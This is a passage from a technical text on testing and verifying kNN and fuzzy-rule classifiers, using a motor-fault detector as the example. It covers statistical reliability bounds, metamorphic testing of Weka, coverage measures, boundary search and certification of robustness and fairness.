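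The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel has a flaw doesn't depend on which input arrives. If it has no flaw, the system never fails. If it has one, the bound takes the worst case, in which the simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. For example, suppose a kNN detector misses one failing motor in 1,000, and a separate rule stops any motor whose vibration exceeds 11 millimetres per second. If the rule has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the pair misses at most one failing motor in 100,000.

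That 1 per cent is hard to justify, though. "Flawless" means that the rule catches every dangerous bearing, so a single bearing that seizes at 6 makes the rule flawed, even if the code is provably correct. False alarms also become more frequent, because either channel can stop the motor.

A proof about the classifier can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose it shows that the label is correct on 90 per cent of the inputs in the operational profile. The overall failure rate is then below one in 1,000 if the rate on the remaining inputs is below one in 100. Showing this takes 299 tests without a failure, drawn from those remaining inputs, instead of 2,995 from the whole profile. The proof has to show that the labels are correct, not just stable.

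### What breaks the bound

A test set establishes less when its tests depend on each other. Suppose 3,000 clean recordings come from only ten motors, 300 from each. If the detector tends to get either all of a motor's recordings right or all of them wrong, the tester has effectively run ten tests, and the bound is 26 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Failures often cluster like this because a system's inputs change gradually and can stay for a while in a region that the system handles badly.

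In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao study how an assessor's confidence in a system changes if the assessor suspects some dependence between tests. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, confidence first rises with the number of tests passed and then falls, because an extremely long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the oracle misses failures. This decline doesn't occur if the assessor has some confidence that the software is completely free of faults. That is hard to claim for a motor-fault detector when healthy and faulty motors sometimes give the same reading, because even the best possible classifier then makes errors.

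**An unrepresentative sample.** *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) notes that conclusions about reliability in use depend on an accurate operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that ordinary accuracy figures depend on the same condition. If every kind of input is at most ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate under test conditions. There is no such limit for a kind of input that the testers could never have drawn, such as a new motor model. Deliberately adding difficult cases is a good way to find faults, but it changes the profile, so the plain bound no longer applies.

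**Wrong labels.** A tester can count only the errors that the labels reveal. If each error has a 20 per cent chance of going unnoticed, 2,995 tests with no observed errors support a claim of 1.25 failures in 1,000 instead of one. The problem is much worse if the labels come from an older detector that misses the same worn bearings as the new one, because no number of tests will reveal those errors.

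The bound applies only to the exact version the tester ran. Adding one example to a kNN detector, changing its scaling or changing its tie rule makes it a different classifier.

**Tests used for tuning.** A developer might try 20 combinations of k and scaling on the same 2,995 tests and keep one that makes no errors. If every combination fails once in 1,000 readings and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes every test is 64 per cent. Allowing for all 20 candidates takes about 6,000 tests, whether or not their errors are related. It is simpler to test the final version once on a fresh test set.

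With k = 1, a kNN classifier normally gets a test example right if that example is also in the store, because its nearest neighbour is itself. A recording made one second after a stored one is nearly as easy to classify. The developers therefore have to put all of each motor's recordings in either the store or the test set.

### Readable rules need as many tests

The bound depends only on the number of tests and the number of errors, so the same counts give the same bound for a four-rule fuzzy detector, a kNN detector with 60,000 examples and a large neural network. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a similar limit for tests that look for harmful behaviour in AI systems. If the true rate of harmful behaviour is low enough, finding none in a fixed number of roughly independent trials isn't informative, however varied the prompts are.

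Anyone can write down the four-rule detector's formula, but the formula gives only the detector's output for a reading. How often that output is wrong also depends on which readings occur and which of the motors that produce them are really worn, and the rules show neither.

A small program or a readable rule base can still justify a stronger prior, or make a proof possible. The stronger prior needs its own evidence, such as a record of how often rule bases approved by reviewers later turned out to be wrong. Such records seem scarce. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures even on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

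### Which results survive a change

Rerunning a few thousand tests usually takes little time for any of these classifiers. Most of the work is in labelling the tests, and the labels stay valid when the classifier changes. A complete rerun gives a new bound as good as the old one, as long as nobody used the tests to choose the change. The three kinds of classifier differ in how much the tester knows about the changed classifier without a rerun.

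Adding, deleting or relabelling a kNN example affects only inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours, as long as the scaling stays the same. In the three-example detector with k = 1, adding a fault example at (3, 1) changes the label of the reading (3.2, 1.5) from "safe" to "fault", because the new example is 0.54 away and the old nearest example was 1.3 away. The reading (1, 2) keeps its label because (1, 1) is still closer. The affected region can still be very large, since an example at the edge of the data may determine the labels of inputs arbitrarily far away.

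Changing a fuzzy rule affects every input on which the rule fires, and in the four-rule detector that is nearly every input. But raising the low–high rule's output from 0.2 to 0.3 adds at most 0.1 to any score, so only tests that scored between 0.4 and 0.5 can get a new label. A tester who kept the scores can identify those tests. If readings are spread evenly over the range, about 3 per cent of labels change.

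Retraining a neural network can change any output, so none of the old results stands without a rerun.

Another check works for all three. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the probability that the two versions disagree, which can be measured without labelled data. If both versions classify 300,000 fresh readings from the operational profile identically, their disagreement rate is below one in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If the old failure rate was below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the new one is below 1.01 in 1,000 with at least 90 per cent confidence, since each of the two bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic, which is the safer direction for an error here. The method suits small edits to examples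 or rules, but a retrained network may well disagree with its predecessor too often for the sum to be useful.

Repairs made in response to a failed test need more care. Suppose a detector makes one error in 2,995 tests, and an engineer adds a stored example that corrects it. A rerun now shows no errors, but the engineer chose the repair to produce that result. A cautious assessor keeps counting the error, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6 errors in 1,000 for the old version, and adds the rate at which the two versions disagree. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and in their view only a long run without errors afterwards can restore confidence.

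An assessor's belief that a new version is at least as good as the old one helps only if it is very strong. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many further miles an updated car would need after the old version had driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the claim about human drivers under the favourable prior. The updated version needs none if the assessor is certain it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99 per cent sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent sure.

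### What an average hides

Suppose a test set of 10,000 recordings follows the operational profile exactly, and the detector makes 12 errors. Its accuracy is 99.88 per cent. Splitting the results by condition gives a different picture:

| Condition | Tests | Errors | Error rate | Upper limit (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,900 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| Common fault | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | 6.8% |
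| Rare fault | 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| All | 10,000 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.19% |

The detector caught the rare fault in all ten tests, but ten tests are too few to rule out that it misses one case in four. If it had missed all ten, its accuracy would still have been 99.78 per cent. A kNN classifier could easily miss them all. With k = 9 and only two stored examples of the rare fault, that label can get at most two of the nine votes, so one of the other two conditions always wins.

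To show that the detector misses fewer than one in 100 cases of the rare fault, a tester needs 299 tests on that fault without a miss. The fault appears in one recording in 1,000, so random sampling would take about 299,000 recordings to find that many cases. Collecting recordings of each fault separately and stating a bound on the miss rate for each is more practical. The recordings then have to represent how the fault occurs in service, and recordings of damage made in a workshop may not.

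Regions of the input space can be as rare as faults. If one reading in 10,000 comes from a motor that runs both very cold and under heavy load, 2,995 random tests have a 74 per cent chance of including no such reading. The detector could be wrong on every such reading and still meet a requirement of one failure in 1,000. With kNN, the stored examples often come from the same collection of recordings as the tests, so the regions without tests tend to be those where the nearest stored examples are far away and errors are most likely. Accuracy on random tests also doesn't show how many labels would change if the readings shifted slightly.

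An average over all readings also does not show how the failures are distributed among the motors. If the cold, heavily loaded readings are spread evenly across the fleet, each owner sees an occasional error, but if they all come from one motor in 10,000, in a cold store, its owner has a detector that is always wrong.

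## Testing when the right answer is unknown

A test set contains only inputs that somebody could label. Testers also want to try readings that no motor has produced, such as a recording with a little noise added or a point halfway between two stored examples. Nobody can check the correct label for such a reading, because there is no corresponding bearing to inspect.

A simulator or a second program can partly replace the missing oracle. A simulator supplies a right answer for any input, but the test is only as good as the simulator. To check whether the code implements the algorithm, a tester can run a second program on the same inputs and look for disagreements. Xie and colleagues warn that a second program may not exist, or that its developers may have made the same mistakes. For kNN this is a minor obstacle, because a programmer can write a slow, exhaustive version in a few dozen lines.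 Ties and rounding will cause some harmless disagreements. The comparison can't reveal a mislabelled example, because both programs use the same examples.

### Comparing two outputs

Metamorphic testing checks whether a change to a program's input or stored data has the predicted effect on its output. This predicted effect is called a metamorphic relation. For example, doubling every number in a list must double its standard deviation, so a program that returns 4.1 for the original list and 9.0 for the doubled list is faulty. The tester can detect this fault without knowing either correct value or having a second program.

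In their review of metamorphic testing, Chen, Kuo and colleagues define metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the algorithm. A violation proves a fault only if every correct program satisfies the relation. In kNN, if there are no ties, reordering the stored examples must leave the label unchanged. Multiplying every feature by ten must also leave it unchanged, because every distance grows tenfold and the neighbours stay the same. Multiplying a single feature can change the label, as it did in the three-example detector, unless the program rescales the features itself.

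Suppose a bug in the distance loop makes each squared difference overwrite the running total instead of adding to it. The distance then depends only on the last feature. For the reading (3.2, 1.5), the faulty program puts both safe examples at a distance of 0.5 and the fault example at 1.5, so it returns "safe", which is correct. If the tester swaps the two features throughout, the fault example becomes the nearest, at 0.8, and the program returns "fault". The order of the features can't matter in kNN, so the program must be wrong. Multiplying every value by ten would not have revealed the bug.

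Other relations that look just as safe can fail even when the program is correct. For example, deleting every stored example of a losing class can change the label. Suppose k = 7 and the neighbours of a reading are three healthy motors, two with worn bearings and two with loose mountings, so the label is "healthy". Deleting every "loose" example brings in two more neighbours. If both have worn bearings, the label changes to "worn" by four votes to three.

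*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using language models to help turn metamorphic relations into checks for automated test programs. Someone still has to prove that each relation is necessary, or the tests will raise false alarms like the one about loose mountings.

Metamorphic testing works well in other fields. Donaldson (2026) used it on compilers for graphics chips, where no single image is the correct output. His tool rewrote graphics programs in ways that should not visibly change the picture, and it found bugs in every combination of chip and driver that his team tested. He describes metamorphic relations as, in effect, partial specifications. These specifications can leave out a lot. For example, a detector that labels everything "healthy" passes both the reordering and scaling tests.

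### The Weka study

Xie and colleagues applied eleven relations to the kNN and naive Bayes classifiers in Weka 3.5.7. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how probable the input's feature values are under each label, treating the features as independent, and combines this with how common each label is. The test data were random, with four features and three labels.

Six of the relations hold for kNN with any k. The other five are certain to hold only for k = 1, or when the predicted label has more than half the votes. Weka's kNN satisfied all six but violated four of the other five. Some violations came from its rule for tied votes. Another revealed that Weka gives every label a small share of the vote before counting. In one case with k = 3, Weka gave 4.2 per cent of the vote to each of three labels that didn't appear in the stored examples. Such a label can't win, because any label among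 the neighbours has at least one full vote more. Xie and colleagues therefore treat this as unexpected behaviour and not as a fault, but the vote shares would mislead a developer who used them as a measure of confidence.

Naive Bayes violated four relations that it had to satisfy. One cause was that Weka rounds each feature's values to a multiple of the average gap between its distinct training values. For the training values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the gap is 2.67, and a new reading of 3.5 rounds to 2.67, as does the lowest training value. If the tester adds 1 to all the data, the training values round to the same numbers as before, but the new reading, now 4.5, rounds to 5.33. It now matches the second-lowest training value, although only the zero point of the scale changed. Weka also lost very small probabilities when it subtracted them from 1.

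In another violation, Weka's naive Bayes classifier sometimes predicted a label that was absent from the training data. This can happen because Weka adds one to the count of each label. With eight examples and six possible labels, a label with no examples gets a probability of 1/14. Xie and colleagues count the violation as a defect, but statisticians often add one deliberately to avoid treating rare events as impossible. Whether it is a defect therefore depends on which version of naive Bayes the specification requires.

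To measure how well the relations detect faults, Xie and colleagues made small random changes to the code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. This produced 24 usable faulty versions of kNN and 26 of naive Bayes. With 300 random inputs, the relations revealed the faults in 19 of the kNN versions and 20 of the naive Bayes versions. In three of the five undetected kNN versions, the tests never ran the altered line.

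| Change to the data in kNN | Relation holds for | Faulty versions revealed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale and shift feature values | any k | 0 |
| Reorder the features | any k | 4 |
| Add a feature with the same value everywhere | any k | 6 |
| Store the input with its predicted label | any k | 2 |
| Duplicate all examples with the predicted label | any k | 0 |
| Give some examples with other labels a new label | any k | 0 |
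| Swap the names of the labels | k = 1 | 15 |
| Add a feature that singles out the predicted label | k = 1 | 12 |
| Duplicate examples with other labels under new names | k = 1 | 2 |
| Remove every example of another label | k = 1 | 15 |
| Remove some examples with other labels | k = 1 | 12 |

Together, the five relations that need k = 1 revealed all 19 versions, while the six general ones revealed only nine. A tester should therefore also run the program with k = 1, even if the product uses k = 3, since most of the code is the same. Rescaling probably revealed nothing because Weka first scales every feature to a common range by default, so the second run nearly repeats the first.

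Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the code was correct. On simulated data with clear differences between the labels, the correct kNN program mislabelled 0.06 per cent of inputs. Six of the 19 faulty versions mislabelled 1.55 per cent or less, and one of them had the same error rate as the correct program. Another of the six contained the overwriting mistake described above, which made the program ignore four of the five features, yet its accuracy was above 98 per cent.

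Metamorphic testing did much worse in a later experiment. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, used the same relations on the same version of Weka's kNN, but with 709 inserted faults, all in lines that the tests executed. The relations revealed only 105 of them, or 14.8 per cent. Saha and Kanewala think the few types of code change in the earlier study did not represent possible faults well.

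The amount of test data may also have mattered. Saha and Kanewala used ten random data sets per relation in at least some of their runs, while the earlier study used 300 inputs. In that study, a pair of runs revealed a detectable kNN fault less than 4 per cent of the time on average. A fault that shows up in 3 per cent of pairs has a 74 per cent chance of going undetected in ten pairs, but almost no chance of going undetected in 300. Either way, the earlier figure of 19 out of 24 is too optimistic as a general estimate, and passing these relations is weak evidence that a kNN program is free of faults.

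### Relations for fuzzy systems

Some relations hold for a fuzzy engine whatever its rules are. In a Sugeno system that uses a weighted average, adding 0.1 to every rule's output must raise the result by exactly 0.1. Duplicating a rule in such a system doubles that rule's weight. In the four-rule motor detector, with a vibration of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.6, listing the high–high rule twice raises the score from 0.288 to about 0.40. The duplicate would not change the score in a strongest-rule system.

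Other relations come from the application. An engineer may require monotonicity, meaning that more vibration or heat never lowers the fault score. The four-rule detector should also be symmetrical in vibration and temperature, because its developers gave them the same importance. Its score should stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone types 0.1 instead of 1 as the output of the high–high rule. The score becomes 0.2a + 0.2b − 0.3ab, which is still symmetrical and within bounds. But at a temperature of 0.9, raising the vibration from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score from 0.145 to 0.138, which violates monotonicity. The tester has to compare scores rather than labels to see this, because the score never exceeds 0.2 and so the label is "healthy" for every input.

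A different typing error, 0.3 instead of 0.2 for the low–high rule, leaves the detector monotonic but breaks the symmetry. The score is 0.36 for the reading (0.2, 0.8) and 0.30 for (0.8, 0.2). If an engineer had made the same mistake in both mixed rules, all three relations would hold.

Research on monotonic fuzzy systems has mostly been about designing monotonic rule bases, and tests of finished ones are harder to find. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) tested monotonicity in 90 other machine-learning models. Their method builds a transparent approximation of the model, uses it to compute inputs that could violate monotonicity, and tries them on the real model. It was more effective and efficient than random and property-based testing. Since it needs only the model's outputs, it should also work on a fuzzy classifier that reports its score.

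### What coverage measures add

Coverage measures show testers which parts of a classifier they haven't exercised. They don't replace an oracle, because a test can fire a rule and produce a wrong output without anyone noticing.

Smith and Kandel's *Verification and Validation in Fuzzy Expert Systems* (1995) adapts coverage analysis from conventional software to fuzzy rules. The simplest measure is the share of rules that fire in at least one test. In the four-rule detector, any reading strictly between 0 and 1 fires all four rules, so one test covers every rule and every pair of overlapping rules. A table with three triangular labels for each of three inputs has 27 rules and 158 overlapping pairs, but eight well-placed tests cover them all. Full coverage shows that every overlapping pair has fired together in at least one test, but it does not show where the output label changes.

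*Functional testing of a fuzzy rulebase*, a Motorola patent by Viot and Harris, sets a stricter standard. It deals with systems in which a rule's firing strength is the smallest degree to which any of its conditions holds, and each output takes the strength of its strongest rule. A test exercises the path from a condition through a rule to an output only if that condition has the smallest degree in the rule and the rule is the strongest for that output. The condition then determines the result, much as in MC/DC.

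In a version of the motor detector built this way, a vibration of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.6 give the low–high rule a strength of 0.6, which comes from the temperature. The other rule with the same output has a strength of only 0.2, so the test exercises the path from "temperature is high". The path from "vibration is low" needs another test, such as a vibration of 0.6 and a temperature of 0.8. The four rules have eight such paths, and covering them all gives good evidence that the program connects the right conditions to the right outputs. But Viot and Harris set the membership degrees directly, so their tests can't detect an error in the vibration at which "high" begins.

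Covering more rules does not reliably find more faults. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (Laaber, Ali and colleagues, 2024) compared test generators on ten versions of the Norwegian cancer registry's rule engine, which uses ordinary rather than fuzzy rules. Of the two tools that covered the most rules, only one was among the three that found the most inserted faults. All the tools had similar code coverage.

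For kNN, a tester can count how many stored examples have served as neighbours, or how many cells the tests have reached. With k = 1, using the stored examples as tests reaches every cell, but no such test can fail. Fresh readings are more informative but reach the cells much more slowly. Reaching all the cells of 60,000 examples takes about 700,000 random readings if every cell is equally likely, and far more if some cells are rare. Full coverage with correctly labelled fresh readings would give every mislabelled example at least one chance to cause a visible error. This argument makes it plausible that coverage helps find faults, but it is not experimental evidence.

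Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's neurons that have been active in at least one test. Two tests may be enough to reach full coverage, even in a network with an astronomical number of on-off combinations. Whether higher neuron coverage leads testers to more faults is disputed. Gaps in neuron coverage are also harder to act on than unfired fuzzy rules or unused kNN examples. A tester can set up the situation an unfired rule describes for an expert to judge, and an unused kNN example is a recording that someone can examine, but an inactive neuron usually doesn't correspond to any particular situation or recording.

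### Searching near the boundary

A tester can look for where the label changes instead of spreading tests evenly. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) describes methods for doing this without an oracle. One method picks two random inputs. If their labels differ, it classifies the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats.

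The three-example detector with k = 1 labels (3.2, 1.5) "safe" and (4, 3) "fault". It labels their midpoint, (3.6, 2.25), "fault", so the border lies between (3.2, 1.5) and the midpoint. Two more steps place it between (3.3, 1.69) and (3.4, 1.88). Each step halves the distance between the two points, so 20 steps would locate the border to within about two millionths.

A border search gives an expert a pair of inputs that shows where the decision changes. The border isn't necessarily a fault, since every useful classifier has borders. In the fuzzy detector, a search along the line of maximum temperature would find the change at a vibration of 0.375, a value no rule mentions, and an engineer could judge whether it makes sense. A search can also find a counterexample to a stability claim.

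Scores can guide the search. In a fuzzy detector with a threshold of 0.5, an input that scores 0.44 is more promising than one that scores 0.30, so the program can keep making small changes that raise the score. With kNN and k = 1, the program can reduce the difference between the distances to the nearest safe example and the nearest fault. For larger k, vote counts are less useful because they stay constant within each cell and so don't show which direction to search.

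*Artificial table testing dynamically adaptive systems* (Munoz and Baudry, 2009) used guided search to test fuzzy rules that reconfigure a web server as its load changes. The search favoured sequences that changed the load abruptly and covered many pairs of conditions. The tests revealed 96 per cent of 90 inserted faults, such as swapping "high" and "low", and the remaining faults had no effect on behaviour. However, every sequence revealed 56 per cent of the faults, so many were easy to find. Munoz and Baudry also compared each faulty version with the original server, an oracle that testers of a new system don't have. A search that produced only abrupt changes would have missed some faults involving "medium", which appeared only when the load changed gradually.

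A search that finds no wrongly labelled patch doesn't prove that none exists. In Zhu and Bayley's experiments with ten hand-written classifiers, the share of random pairs that led to a border ranged from 8 to 62 per cent, depending on the size and position of the regions. If a single wrongly labelled patch fills one ten-thousandth of the input space, a random pair has about a 0.02 per cent chance of having one point inside it and one outside, so a thousand pairs have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The tester can't calculate this chance in practice, because the size of an undiscovered patch is unknown.

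Guided searches can also stop at a point where every small change makes the score worse, even though a violation exists farther away. The 3/n bound requires random draws from the operational profile, so it doesn't apply when a guided search finds no failures. In one study of a fuzzy pendulum controller, simulation missed violations of a required property. Li and colleagues' tool for kNN with possibly corrupted training data combines its search with a certification step.

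## Proving that a nearest-neighbour decision is stable

A guided search that finds no change of label near a reading may have missed one. A certifier rules this out by proof. Even a small region contains infinitely many inputs, so the certifier can't try each one and has to reason about all of them together.

### Ranges instead of distances

Abstract interpretation means running a program on whole sets of inputs at once, using descriptions that cover every possible result. For kNN, the simplest such descriptions are ranges. If each feature of a reading can be off by a known amount, the interval method checks the label as follows:

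1. Put a box around the reading that contains every input within the permitted error.
2. For each stored example, compute the smallest and largest distance between it and any point in the box.
3. Sort the examples by smallest distance.
4. Work out the fewest and the most votes each label can get. One of the first k examples has a certain vote if its largest distance is below the smallest distance of every later example with a different label. Otherwise, its vote is only possible. Later examples that might still be among the k nearest add more possible votes.
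5. Narrow these limits, using the fact that the votes add up to k.
6. Discard every label that another label is certain to beat. If only one label is left, the classifier is stable throughout the box.

Later examples with the same label don't matter in step 4, because exchanging one for the other leaves the count unchanged.

Suppose a classifier stores (1, 5) and (8, 4), both labelled red, and (9, 4), labelled green. It uses Manhattan distance to classify the reading (2, 4), in which each feature can be off by up to 1. The first feature of (8, 4) differs from the reading's by 5 to 7 and the second by 0 to 1, so the distance is between 5 and 8. The same calculation gives 0 to 4 for (1, 5) and 6 to 9 for (9, 4).

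| k | Votes for red | Votes for green | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | red |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | red, or a tie with green |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | red |

With k = 1, the method certifies the label, because (1, 5) is never more than 4 away and the others are always at least 5 away. With k = 2, the ranges of (8, 4) and (9, 4) overlap, so the method can't determine which of them gets the second vote. With k = 3, step 4 again leaves the vote of (8, 4) uncertain, but green has exactly one of the three votes, so red must have two.

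The label is also stable for k = 2. Every reading in the box has a first feature of at most 3, so (8, 4) is always exactly 1 closer than (9, 4). The interval method misses this because it bounds the two distances separately. It compares the largest distance to (8, 4), which occurs when the first feature is 1, with the smallest distance to (9, 4), which occurs when the first feature is 3, even though no single reading has both values.

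No such loss occurs when the two rival examples lie on opposite sides of the box in every feature. In the earlier three-example detector, the reading (3.2, 1.5) lies between the safe example (2, 1) and the fault example (4, 3). Raising both features moves the reading away from the safe example and towards the fault example, so the largest distance to the safe example and the smallest distance to the fault example occur at the same corner of the box. The interval method certifies this reading for any error below 0.15 per feature, and at 0.15 that corner reaches the border.

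### What zonotopes recover

A zonotope represents each number as a central value plus multiples of error terms that lie between −1 and 1. Several numbers can share the same error term, so the zonotope preserves information about how they depend on each other.

Suppose a classifier has one feature and stored examples at 2 and 3 with different labels, and it receives a reading of 0 that can be off by up to 1. Intervals give distances of 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, which overlap, so they can't be used to prove which example is nearer. With zonotopes, the reading is e, an error term between −1 and 1, and the distances are 2 − e and 3 − e. These always differ by 1, so the example at 2 is always nearer and the label is stable.

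Zonotopes represent sums exactly, but they have to approximate squares and absolute values. Each approximation adds an error term unrelated to the others, so zonotopes sometimes fail where intervals succeed. Suppose the reading lies between 0 and 2, the stored examples are at 0 and 4.1, and the program compares squared distances. These distances range from 0 to 4 and from 4.41 to 16.81. The intervals don't overlap, so the interval method certifies the label. The zonotope method approximates the two squares separately, and the extra error terms are large enough that it can't prove which example is nearer. Both methods are sound, so a certifier can run both and accept a proof from either.

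### How many inputs the method certifies

The method's developers built a tool called NAVe and tested it on seven standard datasets, using k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 with both Euclidean and Manhattan distance. They scaled every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, then let all features vary at once by between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their range (at most 5 per cent for the Letter dataset). For a vibration sensor that reads from 0 to 20 millimetres per second, 1 per cent would be an error of 0.2 millimetres per second.

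With zonotopes, NAVe certified more than 80 per cent of test inputs at the following levels, for every k and both distances:

| Dataset | Permitted change in each feature |
|---|---|
| Australian | up to 10% |
| BreastCancer | up to 5% |
| Fourclass, Pendigits | up to 3% |
| Diabetes, Letter, Satimage | up to 0.5% |

These percentages are lower limits, because some inputs without a certificate are also stable. Zonotopes certified more inputs than intervals did in nearly every test, often many more.

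NAVe's developers suggest that the low figure for Letter comes partly from the dataset's size, since more examples and features produce more overlapping ranges. Some of the instability may also be real. Wang and colleagues proved that with a fixed k, decisions become less stable as data accumulate, wherever both labels have some chance of being right.

On the Diabetes dataset, the interval version certified more than 80 per cent of inputs as stable for changes of up to 0.5 per cent, but only about 60 per cent as robust, meaning stable and correctly labelled. Roughly one input in five therefore had a valid proof of stability for a wrong diagnosis. Robustness cannot exceed accuracy, which was only about 70 per cent for this classifier. On the Australian dataset, every test input was stable against changes of 0.1 per cent, so the only inputs that were not robust at that level were those the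 classifier had mislabelled.

A safety case that reports only the share of stable inputs omits the most important figure, the share of robust inputs. That share is harder to measure because it requires true labels.

### Fairness as a kind of stability

Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people alike. If "similar" means that two people differ only in specified ways, this is the same as requiring the label to be stable over a region of inputs. NAVe was tested on two such cases. The recorded race could take any value in Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, and gender could do so in German, a dataset of credit applicants.

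Features such as race aren't numbers, so kNN programs usually replace them with one yes-or-no feature per category. For example, the colours red, green and blue become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A box that contains all three also contains impossible inputs such as (1, 1, 1), which is red, green and blue at once, and these inputs can prevent a proof that the decision is stable.

Suppose a classifier stores a red object of size 1 and a red object of size 3, with different labels, and the input can have any colour and a size between 0 and 1. Over the whole box, the Manhattan distances to the two objects are 0 to 4 and 2 to 6, which overlap. NAVe avoids this overlap by checking each colour separately. For a red input, the distances are 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. For a green or blue input, they are 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. The object of size 1 is nearer in every case, so the label is stable.

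The number of checks multiplies with each such feature, so three features with ten categories each need up to 1,000 checks. Compas grew from 10 features to 370 in this encoding and took the longest, averaging about four minutes per person on a cheap single-processor cloud machine.

When only the sensitive feature could change, NAVe's answers were exact. Averaged over the four values of k, the prediction stayed the same for 64.7 per cent of people in Compas whatever race the record gave, and for 83.8 per cent in German whatever the gender. The fairest k was always 7 in Compas but mostly 1 in German, so neither a large nor a small k is fairer in general.

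Deleting the sensitive feature would raise both figures to 100 per cent, because the distance could no longer depend on it. But a classifier can still treat groups differently through other features related to race or gender, and this test can't detect that. The test also doesn't show whether the predictions are right, so a classifier that refused everyone credit would score 100 per cent.

### Finding the exact distance to a different label

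A certifier can also compute how far a reading has to move before its label changes. The classifier is stable at every shorter distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) showed how to find the smallest change by solving a series of quadratic programs, each of which minimises a squared distance subject to linear conditions. With Euclidean distance, the border between two stored examples is flat, so linear conditions can describe each region that would give a different label.

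The paper also introduced an early verification method based on the dual problem. Every minimisation problem of this kind has a dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the true minimum. A program can therefore stop early and still have a guaranteed distance, though it may be shorter than the true minimum.

For k = 1, a guaranteed distance of this kind takes only arithmetic. For a reading x, a safe example s and a fault example f, the distance from x to the border between them is

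[D(x, f)² − D(x, s)²] / [2 D(s, f)].

For the reading (3.2, 1.5), with safe example (2, 1) and fault example (4, 3), the distance to the border between the two examples is (2.89 − 1.69) / (2 × 2.83), or about 0.21. A fault example can be the nearest only if it is closer than every safe example, so the reading has to cross the border between that fault example and each safe one. The largest of these border distances is therefore a guaranteed minimum for how far the reading must move before that fault example is nearest. The smallest of these minimums over all the fault examples is a guaranteed minimum for how far the reading must move before the classifier's decision changes.

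The guaranteed distance can be smaller than the true one. Suppose the reading is (0, 0), the only fault example is (0, 4), and the safe examples are (−1, 3) and (1, 3). The border between the fault example and each safe example is about 2.12 from the reading, but an input is labelled "fault" only if it lies beyond both borders. The nearest such input is at (0, 3), a distance of 3. The formula cannot certify distances between 2.12 and 3, but an exact method can.

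### Searching outwards through the cells

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents an exact method called GeoAdEx. It starts in the Voronoi cell containing the reading, which is the region where the same k examples are nearest. The program measures the distance from the reading to each wall of the cell and queues the walls, nearest first. It then takes the nearest wall from the queue and checks the cell behind it. If that cell has a different label, the search ends. Otherwise, the program adds the new cell's walls to the queue and continues.

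The program checks the walls in order of distance, so the first one that leads to a different label is the nearest such wall. For the reading (3.2, 1.5) in the three-example detector with k = 1, the cell of (2, 1) has two walls, at distances of 0.21 and 1.7. The nearer one leads to the fault cell, so the exact distance to a different label is 0.21.

If time runs out, the distance to the last wall taken from the queue is still a guaranteed minimum for the distance to the nearest change of label, because the program has already processed everything closer. The nearest change of label found so far gives a maximum. An engineer can often use these limits to tell whether the label is stable without waiting for the exact distance. For example, if sensor error can move the input by at most 0.1 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.15, the label is stable.

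The number of cells is the main obstacle. With 490 stored examples, there can be up to 19 million cells for k = 3 and about 1.3 quadrillion for k = 7. In high dimensions, a cell can also have very many walls. For k above 1, Sitawarin and colleagues therefore used an approximation that considers only a limited number of nearby examples when it looks for neighbouring cells. Because it can miss a cell, it provides neither the exact answer nor the guaranteed minimum. It only searches for counterexamples, so its results for k = 3, 5 and 7 are not certificates.

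GeoAdEx was very good at finding small changes to an input that alter its label. Sitawarin and colleagues compared it with three earlier attacks on seven datasets. On average, the changes it found were smaller than those found by the best earlier attack by 11 per cent for k = 3, 8 per cent for k = 5 and 4 per cent for k = 7. On Diabetes with k = 3, the average smallest change was 0.1055 for the best earlier attack and 0.0786 for GeoAdEx. The earlier attack therefore overestimated the average distance to a different label by at least a third, and the true distance may be smaller still. GeoAdEx had its clearest advantage on datasets whose classes overlap, where a mistaken claim of stability is most likely.

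GeoAdEx was also slow. For k = 1, both it and the 2019 quadratic-programming method give exact answers, but on a dataset of 15,000 stored letters GeoAdEx took 7,450 seconds and the older method took 78. Working outwards from the nearest reading is still an elegant way to get limits on both sides.

An engineer also has to convert the guaranteed distance into an error per sensor. If each of d sensors can be off by up to t, the input can move a distance of up to t√d. A guaranteed distance of 0.21 therefore covers errors of about 0.15 per sensor with two sensors, but only 0.021 with 100. A box method such as NAVe works with the individual errors directly.

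### Following which examples can be closer

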